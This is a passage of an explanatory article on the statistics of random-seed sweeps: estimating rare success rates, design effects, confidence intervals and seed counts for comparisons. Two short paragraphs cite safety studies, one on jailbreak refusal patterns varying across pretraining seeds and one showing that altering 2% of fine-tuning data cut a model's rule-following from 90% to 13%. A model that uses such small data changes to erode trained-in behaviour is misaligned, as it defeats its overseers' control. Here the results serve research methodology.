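Many individual outcomes flipped, but in both directions, and the overall rates barely changed. Some flips reflected large changes in accuracy, with one seed falling from 80% to zero and another rising from 25% to 100%. Others depended on the threshold. As it varied between 60% and 80%, the number of flips ranged from 45 to 62 for the threads and from 8 to 23 for the GPU.

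The 95% confidence intervals range from 2.2 points worse to 6.9 points better for four threads compared with one, and from 9.8 points worse to 7.8 points better for the GPU compared with the CPU. They rule out a large effect on these success rates, but not a two-point increase, which would triple the rate of an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs.

Dufour and colleagues, by contrast, found that rounding hardly changed the FID scores of their image generators. They trained 24 networks with identical random choices, and rounding alone drove the weights apart by 5 to 6% of their overall size. FID is a graded score over 50,000 images, and two different networks can easily score equally well on it. In the addition task, most runs either find the rule or fail, so a tiny difference can lead to a very different result. Ootani leaves open whether rounding matters as much in large networks.

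### Three conclusions that did not survive

Ootani had already drawn three wrong conclusions from early results. Two were that changing the thread count lowered the success rate from 95% to 55%, and that the success rate was 45% on a GPU and 95% on the CPU. Both effects disappeared in the larger comparisons above.

In the third case, a small network failed because it had too little training data, although the task had looked too hard for a network of its size. The network had to compute a × b + c × d for four digits and give the last digit of the result. When Ootani trained it on about 8% of the 10,000 possible problems, none of ten seeds succeeded. With 40%, all five seeds succeeded, so the network was large enough.

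Another experiment supports this explanation. With only 160 training examples, a single network never learned the task in ten attempts, even when the examples showed the intermediate steps. Ootani then split the same number of examples between two chained networks, one for multiplying and one for adding. With the better training setting, all ten pairs succeeded. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the full problems, but 80 examples cover 80% of the possible multiplications of two digits.

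The paper attributes all three mistakes to seeds. That fits the first two, but the third, the wall, had persisted across ten seeds and disappeared when the training setup changed. Running the failing setup hundreds of times could have revealed an occasional success, but it would not have shown that more data made success routine. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, had a similarly large effect. On simple addition, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 90% at a setting of 0.1 and zero at 1.0.

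### What a lucky seed is worth

Researchers who find a rare success often record its seed. In Ootani's counts, 53 of the 74 seeds that succeeded with one thread (72%) also succeeded with four, compared with 27% of all seeds, so reusing a recorded seed would have raised the chance of success without guaranteeing it.

Knowing that a seed had succeeded on the CPU barely helped predict whether it would succeed on the GPU. Of the 86 seeds that succeeded on the CPU, 76 (88%) also succeeded on the GPU, compared with 85% of all seeds. If the seed had had no influence once the processor changed, about 25 of the 100 outcomes would have changed, not many more than the 19 that did.

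A seed number needs to be reported with the thread count, the processor and the software versions. Even a complete record only helps someone repeat one run, and doesn't show that the starting weights were good. Yang and Park's best seed lost its advantage when the same starting weights were trained on data in a different order.

A sweep that estimates a success rate usually doesn't need to vary the hardware deliberately. Ootani recommends fixing the thread count and processor and reporting both. For comparisons between two conditions, Ootani recommends using the same seeds in each, which also allows paired tests.

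### Several runs from one parent

Language models usually go through pretraining and then fine-tuning. Because pretraining is expensive, most researchers start all their fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model, called the parent. Different fine-tuning seeds produce different models, but all of them inherit whatever the parent's seed determined.

This is a problem for estimating how often the whole process succeeds, pretraining included, because all the runs share a single pretraining run. A researcher who only wants to know how often fine-tuning a particular published model succeeds can treat the runs as independent.

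Yang and Park's experiment shows how much these two rates can differ. They chose seven parents and fine-tuned each one 14 times. With a success threshold of 0.30, all 14 runs succeeded for two parents, and all 14 failed for another two, never scoring above 0.10. The other three parents had some successes and some failures. A researcher with only one parent could have reported a success rate of 0% or 100%, although only 5.4% of the 278 original runs passed that threshold.

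Something similar can happen with safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small language models. They found that refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds.

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied midtraining, which here means extra training, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents about how a model should behave. In their main task, the model assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a written charter or choose the cheapest crew. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted,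 the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

Each of these percentages comes from 3,000 decisions by a single trained model, so it describes only one run. To see how much the result would change with another fine-tuning run, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned each of five midtrained versions of a 12-billion-parameter model several times. This separates differences between the midtrained versions from differences between fine-tuning runs. It can't show the effect of the pretraining seed, because all five versions came from one pretrained model.

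They acknowledge that most of their other results rest on one seed per condition. The direction of the main result has better support than its exact size, because the same change in the fine-tuning data also lowered charter-following from 75% to 5% in a 27-billion-parameter model and from 65% to 9% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

*Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) reports the spread over three fine-tuning runs from a single pretrained model in one table, and the spread over three pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once, in another. The second spread still includes some variation from fine-tuning, but a reader can see which process each table describes.

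### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard way to correct for this kind of grouping. Suppose that a sweep has m runs from each parent, and that ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs with the same parent. If single results have variance s², the average of the m runs has variance

(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance that independent runs would give. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the grouping inflates that variance. The effective number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0, the parents make no difference and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all runs from one parent agree, so the design effect is m and the effective number of runs is the number of parents.

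Yang and Park provide a realistic value of ρ. They picked 43 parents at random and fine-tuned each of them with ten seeds, 430 runs in all. The correlation between scores from the same parent was 0.736. (It was 0.899 for the seven parents above, but they had chosen those to cover the full range of results, which exaggerates the differences between parents.) The design effect is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.736 = 7.62,

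so the 430 runs are worth about 430 / 7.62 = 56 independent ones. Suppose that 10% of them had succeeded. Treating all 430 as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10 ± 2.8%, but the corrected interval is 10 ± 7.8%. Strictly, ρ should then be the correlation between passes and failures, which can differ from the correlation between scores.

More fine-tuning runs per parent would hardly have increased the effective number of runs. As m grows, that number approaches a limit of 58, the number of parents divided by ρ. Two runs per parent would already have given about 50.

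The best number of runs per parent depends on the relative costs. If pretraining a new parent costs C and one fine-tuning run costs c, a fixed budget gives the most precise average when

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

In Yang and Park's setup, pretraining took about 20 times as many steps as fine-tuning, so the formula gives m = 2.7, or about three runs per parent. For a large language model, C/c can be in the thousands, so many runs per parent make sense, but estimating ρ requires more than one parent.

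## How many seeds are needed to see a rare outcome at least once?

To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a researcher needs about 3/p independent runs, where p is the probability that a single run produces it. For an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs, that is about 300 runs. If none of the 300 produces the outcome, the researcher can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Measuring the rate takes many times more runs than seeing the outcome once.

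### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One run fails with probability 1 − p, two runs both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

Pr(at least one success in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of a success, the chance that every run fails must be 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

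n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole run. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Success rate | Chance that 5 runs include a success | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 41% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 35 | 149 | 228 |
| 0.75% | 3.7% | 93 | 398 | 612 |
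| 1 in 512 | 1.0% | 355 | 1,533 | 2,356 |

The 0.75% row uses the success rate from the 50,000-network lookup-table study. At that rate, only about one in 27 five-run experiments would find a successful network. Training 1/p networks, where p is the probability of the outcome, is not enough to reliably see it. For example, 512 runs would miss a 1-in-512 outcome 37% of the time.

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models to recognise made-up answers, using four sizes of training set, and repeated each of the 36 setups 59 times. They counted a run as a failure if the model scored below 70%. In 19 setups, none of the first five runs failed. But only 12 setups had a failure rate of 10% or less over all 59 runs, so at least seven of the 19 failed more often than that. It is easy to miss such a problem with five runs, because a setup that fails 10%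 of the time has a 59% chance of no failures in five runs.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

John Koza used the formula for n in 1992 to measure the cost of genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through random variation and selection. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, apply it to neural networks and other models that learn by gradually lowering a loss. If p(t) is the share of runs that succeed within t training steps, and z is the desired chance of at least one success, then

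total steps = t × ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − p(t)).

Suppose that 2% of runs succeed within 1,000 steps and 10% within 10,000. A 95% chance of at least one success would then require 149 short runs, totalling 149,000 steps, or 29 long runs, totalling 290,000. Poli and Yilmaz found that a single run was enough for modest accuracy targets, but that reaching a model's limit required many short, independent restarts. Short restarts would fail on a task with grokking because they would stop before generalisation appeared.

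The calculation also requires an estimate of p, and Poli and Yilmaz warn that the result is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For example, two successes in 200 runs are compatible with any rate from 0.12% to 3.6%. A 95% chance of another success could therefore require anywhere from about 80 to 2,500 runs. A researcher who doesn't know p can instead plan for the smallest rate that would matter.

### What zero successes rule out

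Now suppose that all n runs fail. A high success rate would make that result unlikely, but a low one would not. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which n failures in a row would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no serious injuries in a small series of operations. The paper applied the rule to published reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one report and 12 in 100 in another.

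| Failed runs, with no successes | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Bayesian bound with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 53% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 39% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |

The rule of three always gives a higher bound than the exact formula. It is a third higher at five runs, 16% higher at ten and 5% higher at 30. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for samples above 30, and the exact formula is just as easy to use for smaller sweeps.

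When Qin and colleagues left out centre-embedded statements, none of their 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule, but by these bounds the true rate could still have been as high as 5.8%. All five ordinary networks that Baan and colleagues trained on lookup tables failed, so their true success rate could have been as high as 45%.

The numerator changes with the confidence level and is 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is about 3.7/n. Two papers with the same number of failed runs can therefore report different bounds and both be correct.

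*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small medical trials. In one example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug were expected to lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also took a protective treatment and none lost hearing, the investigators could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment was below 31%.

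Such a plan only works if no patient, or no run, shows the outcome. If 299 runs all lack the outcome, they rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. But if the true rate were 0.1%, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of those runs showed the outcome, which would push the upper bound above 1%. A plan that allows for one such run needs 473 runs. Choi and colleagues make a similar calculation for users who want 90% confidence that a setup fails at most 10% of the time. The setup passes if it has no failures in 22 runs, or at most two in 59. A setup with a true failure rate of 5% would pass the 59-run test only 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 128 runs.

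### The upper bound is not an estimate

The upper bound is the highest plausible rate, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes a best guess of 2/(5n) after n failures, derived by minimising the largest expected error. After 100 failures, this gives 0.4%.

A single best guess can create false confidence, as an example from Quigley and colleagues shows. A hospital had two incidents in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then introduced an extra check and had no incidents in the next 125 insertions, for which the formula gives a rate of 0.32%. Quigley and colleagues take this as a sign that the risk fell. But if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no incidents in those 125 insertions.

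Assuming that the rate equals the upper bound of 3/n is cautious if the outcome is harmful, but optimistic if it is wanted. For example, after 100 failures, a researcher who assumed a 3% success rate would expect a 95% chance of at least one success in 99 more runs. The true rate is probably much lower, and a Bayesian calculation shows that the chance may be closer to 50%.

### The Bayesian version

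A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher believes about p before the sweep, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the updated distribution has density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that p is above some value b is (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% gives

Bayesian upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or roughly 3/(n + 1).

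This bound is almost the same as the exact bound, but it means that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that p is below it. The exact bound comes from a method that covers the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that value is.

The Bayesian version can also predict future runs. With a uniform prior and n failures so far, the chance that the next n runs all fail is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. So after 100 failures, another 100 runs have about an even chance of producing at least one success, and could easily produce several. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly treated three as an upper limit on the number of events in a second experiment of the same size. They suggest four instead.

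Different priors can give different results when no run succeeds. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to express ignorance, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It lowers the 95% upper bound from about 3/n to about 1.9/n.

Informative priors can matter even more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but an older dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that figure, the bound fell to 0.11%. Stronger and weaker versions of the prior gave bounds no higher than 0.4%.

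A researcher could likewise centre a prior on the success rate of a similar training setup. This would often be hard to defend, because small changes to the setup can alter the rate enormously, as changing the weight decay did in Ootani's addition task.

These priors all assume that p is not exactly zero. Suppose instead that a researcher initially gives p = 0 a 50% chance and treats all other rates as equally likely. After 100 failures, the probability that success is impossible rises to 99%. If the only alternative is a rate of 1%, it rises to only 73%. The first figure is higher mainly because the uniform prior gave little weight to rates below 1%, which 100 failures can't rule out. Anyone who uses a Bayesian argument to call an outcome impossible should therefore state how much weight the prior gave to very low rates.

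### Seeing an outcome and measuring its rate

One success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. With more successes, a researcher can estimate it more precisely and compare the successful networks with each other.

If p is small, the number of successes in n runs approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of successes, λ = np:

Pr(exactly k successes) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!.

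For a 95% chance of at least five successes, the chance of four or fewer must be 5%:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24) = 0.05.

The solution is λ = 9.15, so the sweep needs about 9.15/p runs. It would need about 4.74/p runs for at least two successes and 15.7/p for at least ten.

These numbers also extend the rule of three to cases with one or more successes. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.74/n after one success in n seeds, and about 9.15/n after four. At those rates, the chance of seeing so few successes would be only 5%.

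Five successes still don't measure the rate well. The 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimated rate to 2.3 times the estimate. To find out how many successes are enough, we can divide the standard error of the estimate by the rate itself:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p ≈ 1/√(np), when p is small.

A 95% interval for the rate extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With 100 expected successes, that distance is 1.96/√100, or about 20%, of the rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs.

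| Success rate | Runs for a 95% chance of one success | Runs for a 95% chance of five successes | Runs to measure the rate to within about 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 149 | 460 | 5,000 |
| 0.75% | 398 | 1,220 | 13,300 |
| 1 in 512 | 1,533 | 4,690 | 51,200 |

Measuring a rare outcome's rate to within 20% therefore takes more than 30 times as many runs as getting a 95% chance of seeing it once. The lookup-table study could measure the rate of its rare outcome to within about 10% only because its networks were small enough to train 50,000 times.

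### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

Researchers also need a range for the rate when a sweep contains only a few successes. The standard (or Wald) interval, which many textbooks teach, is a poor choice for rare outcomes. It is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, so after zero successes it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known exactly.

A larger sample does not always make the standard 95% interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because the upper end of the interval for exactly one success is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. About 15% of sweeps of this size contain exactly one success, and at 592 trials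 their intervals all miss the true rate.

Two better methods are the Wilson interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k successes in n runs, the 95% Wilson interval is

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval for k successes in n seeds contains every rate p for which the observed rate k/n lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of k/n. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would.

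In Yang and Park's city experiment, three of 278 runs reached an accuracy of 0.40, an observed rate of 1.08%. The three methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.14% | 2.29% |
| Wilson | 0.37% | 3.12% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.22% | 3.12% |

The standard interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is much lower than those of the other two. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals have about the same upper end, but the lower end is about 1 in 270 for Wilson and 1 in 450 for Clopper-Pearson.

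The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often much more, so it is wider than it needs to be. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and for the extra sample size needed to offset it. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior for samples of up to 40, and a simple modification of the standard interval for larger samples.

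However, they also show that the Wilson interval can miss the true rate too often when that rate is very low. After a single success, its lower end is about 0.18/n, compared with 0.025/n for Clopper-Pearson. If the true rate is just below 0.18/n, about 16% of sweeps will contain a success and their Wilson intervals will miss the true rate, so the "95%" interval covers it only 84% of the time. For a lone success in a large sweep, the Clopper-Pearson interval is safer. In 500 runs, its lower end would be about 1 in 20,000, while Wilson's would be about 1 in 2,800.

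### Stopping at the first success

A researcher who only wants one successful network can stop as soon as it appears. Since there may never be one, the plan also needs a maximum number of runs. With a maximum of M runs, the expected number is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴹ] / p.

Suppose a researcher trains one seed at a time and stops at the first success or after 398 runs. This limit gives a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 0.75% of runs. The search will stop after 127 runs on average if the true rate is 0.75%, and after 50 if it is 2%. If no run succeeds, the researcher can use the ordinary zero-success bound for 398 runs, because the rule stops the search early only after a success.

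Estimating the rate after an early stop is harder. If the first success comes on run N, the obvious estimate is 1/N. But lucky early successes produce very high estimates, and without a maximum the average estimate is

average of 1/N = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

If the true rate were 0.75%, the average estimate would be 3.7%, almost five times too high. Limiting each search to 398 runs would barely change this. The average estimate would be 26% for a true rate of 10%, and 1.2% for a true rate of 1 in 512, which is more than six times too high. The estimate would exceed the true rate in nearly two-thirds of searches.

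A search that stops at the first success shows that the outcome can occur, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the first success comes on run 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate, accounting for the stopping rule, is 0.025% to 3.7%, or about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 27.

Waiting for more successes makes the estimate more useful. According to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008), J. B. S. Haldane first discussed this approach in 1945. The researcher continues until a preset number of successes, r. If the r-th success comes on run N, the estimate

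(r − 1) / (N − 1)

is correct on average whenever r is at least 2, as *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) explains. The naive estimate, r/N, is about 11% too high on average when r is 10 and p is small. For r = 1, the only estimate that is correct on average is 100% if the first run succeeds and zero otherwise, which is useless in practice.

Waiting for r successes gives a relative precision that hardly depends on p. Waiting for 100 successes gives an interval of roughly plus or minus 20% whether the rate is 2% or 0.2%, so the researcher doesn't need to guess the rate beforehand. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reviews methods that guarantee such relative precision. But the number of runs has no limit, so *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) adds a maximum sample size and calculates intervals that account for it.

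Stopping when the results look reassuring makes a wrong approval more likely. Suppose a developer wants to show that a setup fails at most 10% of the time, and the true rate is 10% or barely above it. A test that requires 22 runs without a failure has a 9.8% chance of wrongly approving the setup. If the developer responds to a bad result by continuing to 59 runs and accepting up to two failures in total, that chance rises to 12.9%. Choi and colleagues recommend fixing the stages in advance and dividing the permitted error between them. For a total error of 10%, a developer could allow 5% at each of two stages.

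### When the assumptions fail

These formulas all assume that runs are independent. If runs resemble each other, they are less likely to include a rare success. In an extreme case, 2% of pretrained models might succeed in every fine-tuning run and the others in none. The overall success rate would be 2%, but 149 fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would have only a 2% chance of including a success, compared with 95% if the runs were independent. In less extreme cases, the design effect gives a rough correction. Yang and Park's 430 fine-tuning runs were equivalent to about 56 independent ones, so if all 430 had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have been about 5%, rather than the 0.7% for 430 independent runs.

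These bounds also assume one fixed setup. If a researcher trains 20 different setups five times each and every run fails, the 3% bound for 100 runs still applies to the average success rate across the setups. But any one of them could have a success rate of up to 45%, because it had only five runs. A bound can also be far too low once the training data changes. One of Choi and colleagues' setups, which trained a model to detect made-up answers to questions, had no failures in 59 runs, giving a 95% upper bound of 5% on its failure rate. When they applied almost the same procedure to dialogue data, 20 of 29 runs failed.

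Finally, the test has to recognise a success when it occurs. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advise readers of medical studies that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. Active monitoring and checklists find substantially more than less focused methods. If a test detects only a share s of the successful runs, then

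chance of detecting at least one success = 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ,

and the upper bound after n apparent failures is about 3/(sn). With a test that misses half of all successes, 100 apparent failures allow a true rate of 6%, and a search for a rare outcome needs twice as many runs.

False alarms cause the opposite error. Suppose 1% of failed runs pass the test by mistake. A sweep of 398 runs would then have a 98% chance of producing at least one apparent success, even if the outcome never occurred. Retesting would catch networks that passed by luck. But if the wrong behaviour also earns a pass, the same network will pass again, and the researcher would need a different kind of test to find the mistake.

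## How many seeds are needed to show that one method succeeds more often than another?

The number depends mainly on the gap between the two success rates. Telling 50% from 90% takes about 25 runs per method, telling 10% from 20% takes about 200, and telling 1% from 2% takes over 2,000. Researchers have mostly studied the easier problem of comparing two average scores.

### Comparing average scores

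A comparison can produce a false alarm (a reported difference between equally good methods) or miss a real difference. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, called the significance level, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, called the statistical power.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to plan such a comparison in reinforcement learning. They recommend Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the average scores by its standard error:

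t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where x̄ is a method's average score, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. The difference is significant if t is far enough from zero. The cut-off is about 2 for large samples and higher for small ones. The bootstrap is an alternative that draws new samples from the observed scores, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference thousands of times. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the result is significant.

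"How Many Random Seeds?" first compares two sets of five runs of the same program, which controls a simulated running robot, as though they came from different algorithms. Welch's test (p = 0.031) and the bootstrap both wrongly showed a significant difference.

They then compared two versions of an algorithm that really differed. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test found no significant difference. They calculated that if the true gap was the observed 1,382 points, five runs per version would miss it 51% of the time and ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. For the usual two-sided test, the same calculation gives 68% and 31%, and about 13 runs per version are needed to bring the chance of a miss below 20%.

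Calculating the number of seeds needed requires an estimate of the standard deviation, which a small pilot study can easily underestimate. In one example from Colas and colleagues, an unlucky pilot of five runs would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs per method when 17 were necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, but even that is too few for rare outcomes. If a method succeeds in 0.75% of runs, 86% of 20-run pilots will contain no successes, and the estimated standard deviation will describe only the failures.

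The study measured the false-alarm rate directly by repeatedly comparing random groups drawn from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, the bootstrap had a false-alarm rate of about 10%, because five runs poorly represent the full spread of results. The rate for Welch's test was slightly above 5%, possibly because the scores seemed to form two clusters.

In a follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) tried six tests on simulated scores. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per method. Rank-based tests such as Mann–Whitney, which researchers often use when scores don't follow a bell curve, had false-positive rates above 10% on two-cluster scores with unequal spreads, however many runs there were. Welch's test did better, though its false-positive rate was still slightly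 too high on two-cluster scores with fewer than ten runs. For 80% power, Colas and colleagues suggest about 100 runs per method to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 for two.

### Why the average can be the wrong target

In those simulations, the better method raised both clusters by the same amount. In a seed sweep, a method may instead put more runs in the upper cluster without moving either cluster, or change the scores of the failed runs without changing the success rate. An average score combines these effects.

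In the lookup-table study, for example, training on pairs alone raised the success rate from 0.75% to 5.55% but also left more networks at the baseline level. Suppose successes score 95%, and failures average 19% with the original training and about 15% with pairs alone. Both groups would then have the same average, so comparing averages would not reveal the improvement, however many runs were used. A method could also achieve a higher average by raising every failure's score from 19% to 25%, without producing any successes.

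The remedy is to apply the same success threshold to both methods and compare how many runs pass. This discards how far each run was from the threshold, so if the scores form a single bell curve, detecting a small difference takes at least 57% more runs than it would by comparing averages.

### Comparing two success rates

If each run counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, its variance is p(1 − p). With n runs per method, the difference between the observed rates therefore has a standard error of

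√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

An observed difference must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of experiments to pass that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Since 2.80² is about 7.85, the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the equivalent formula for averages, with the variances of the scores in place of p(1 − p). Stricter standards raise the constant. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* lists 10.5 for 90% power and 11.7 for a 1% significance level. A researcher making five comparisons could keep the chance of any false alarm below about 5% by using the 1% level for each. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one would then take 292 runs per method instead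 of 196.

| True success rates | Runs per method from the formula | Actual power of Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 63% |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | about 75% |
| 0.75% and 5.55% | 204 | 76% |

The last row uses the rates from the lookup-table study. In a new experiment with 204 runs per method, one method would succeed 1.5 times on average and the other 11.3 times. The formula assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve, which is badly wrong for such small counts. The weaker method would have no successes in about a fifth of such experiments.

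Fisher's exact test avoids that assumption. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates the probability that chance would divide them at least as unevenly if the methods were equally good. For example, if two methods have ten runs each and all five successes come from one method, the p-value is 0.033; with four successes, it would be 0.087. In large sweeps of equal size, if one method never succeeds, the other needs at least six successes for a significant result.

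With small counts, only certain p-values are possible, so the test's false-alarm rate is usually well below 5%, which also lowers its power. For the first row of the table, 24 runs per method would raise the power to 83%, and for the last row about 220 would raise it to 80%. *Statistical primer* gives a slightly different formula that pools the two rates, but the resulting 20, 199 and 207 runs are still too few.

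Simulation is a safer way to check a plan. A short program can draw a random number of successes for each method from the assumed rates, apply Fisher's test and repeat this thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power. The same program can show how the power changes if the assumed rates are wrong or one method gets more runs than the other.

### Pairing runs by seed

Another way to increase power is to train both methods with the same seeds and compare them seed by seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the benefit. With n seeds, the difference between the averages has variance

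(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same seed. A positive correlation makes the comparison more precise, a correlation of zero changes nothing, and a negative one makes it worse.

Sharma tested this on a simulated economy in which a government learns to set taxes, either with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations were mostly above 0.9. In one version, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.052 for the reduction. Treating the same runs as unpaired gave an interval that included zero. Sharma suggests that each seed led both policies into the same broad tax regime, so most of the variation between seeds cancelled out.

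For successes and failures, the paired test is McNemar's. It ignores every seed on which the methods agree. If b is the number of seeds on which only the first method succeeds, and c the number on which only the second does, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The reasoning is that if the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin flip.

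When the methods disagree on fewer than about 20 seeds, calculating the coin-flip probabilities directly is better. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the standard exact calculation is too cautious and recommended the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. If one method wins on nine seeds and the other on two, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

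Ootani's comparison of 1 and 4 processor threads used 300 seeds. The outcome differed between the two settings for 49 of them, split 28 to 21, which is not a significant difference (McNemar's statistic 1.0, p = 0.32). Pairing runs by seed reduced the standard error of the difference from 3.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Without pairing, that precision would have required more than twice as many runs. But the two settings differed only in rounding, and most changes of method alter training far more, which weakens the link between runs with the same seed.

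The possible saving is also smaller for rare outcomes. If the methods disagree on a share d of seeds, the approximate number of seeds for 80% power is

n ≈ 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For success rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 196 seeds if the two methods' outcomes on the same seed are unrelated. In the best case, where every seed that succeeds with the weaker method also succeeds with the stronger one, 71 seeds are enough. For rates of 0.75% and 5.55%, the best case lowers the number only from 204 to 156, because nearly all of the stronger method's successes must come from seeds on which the weaker one fails.

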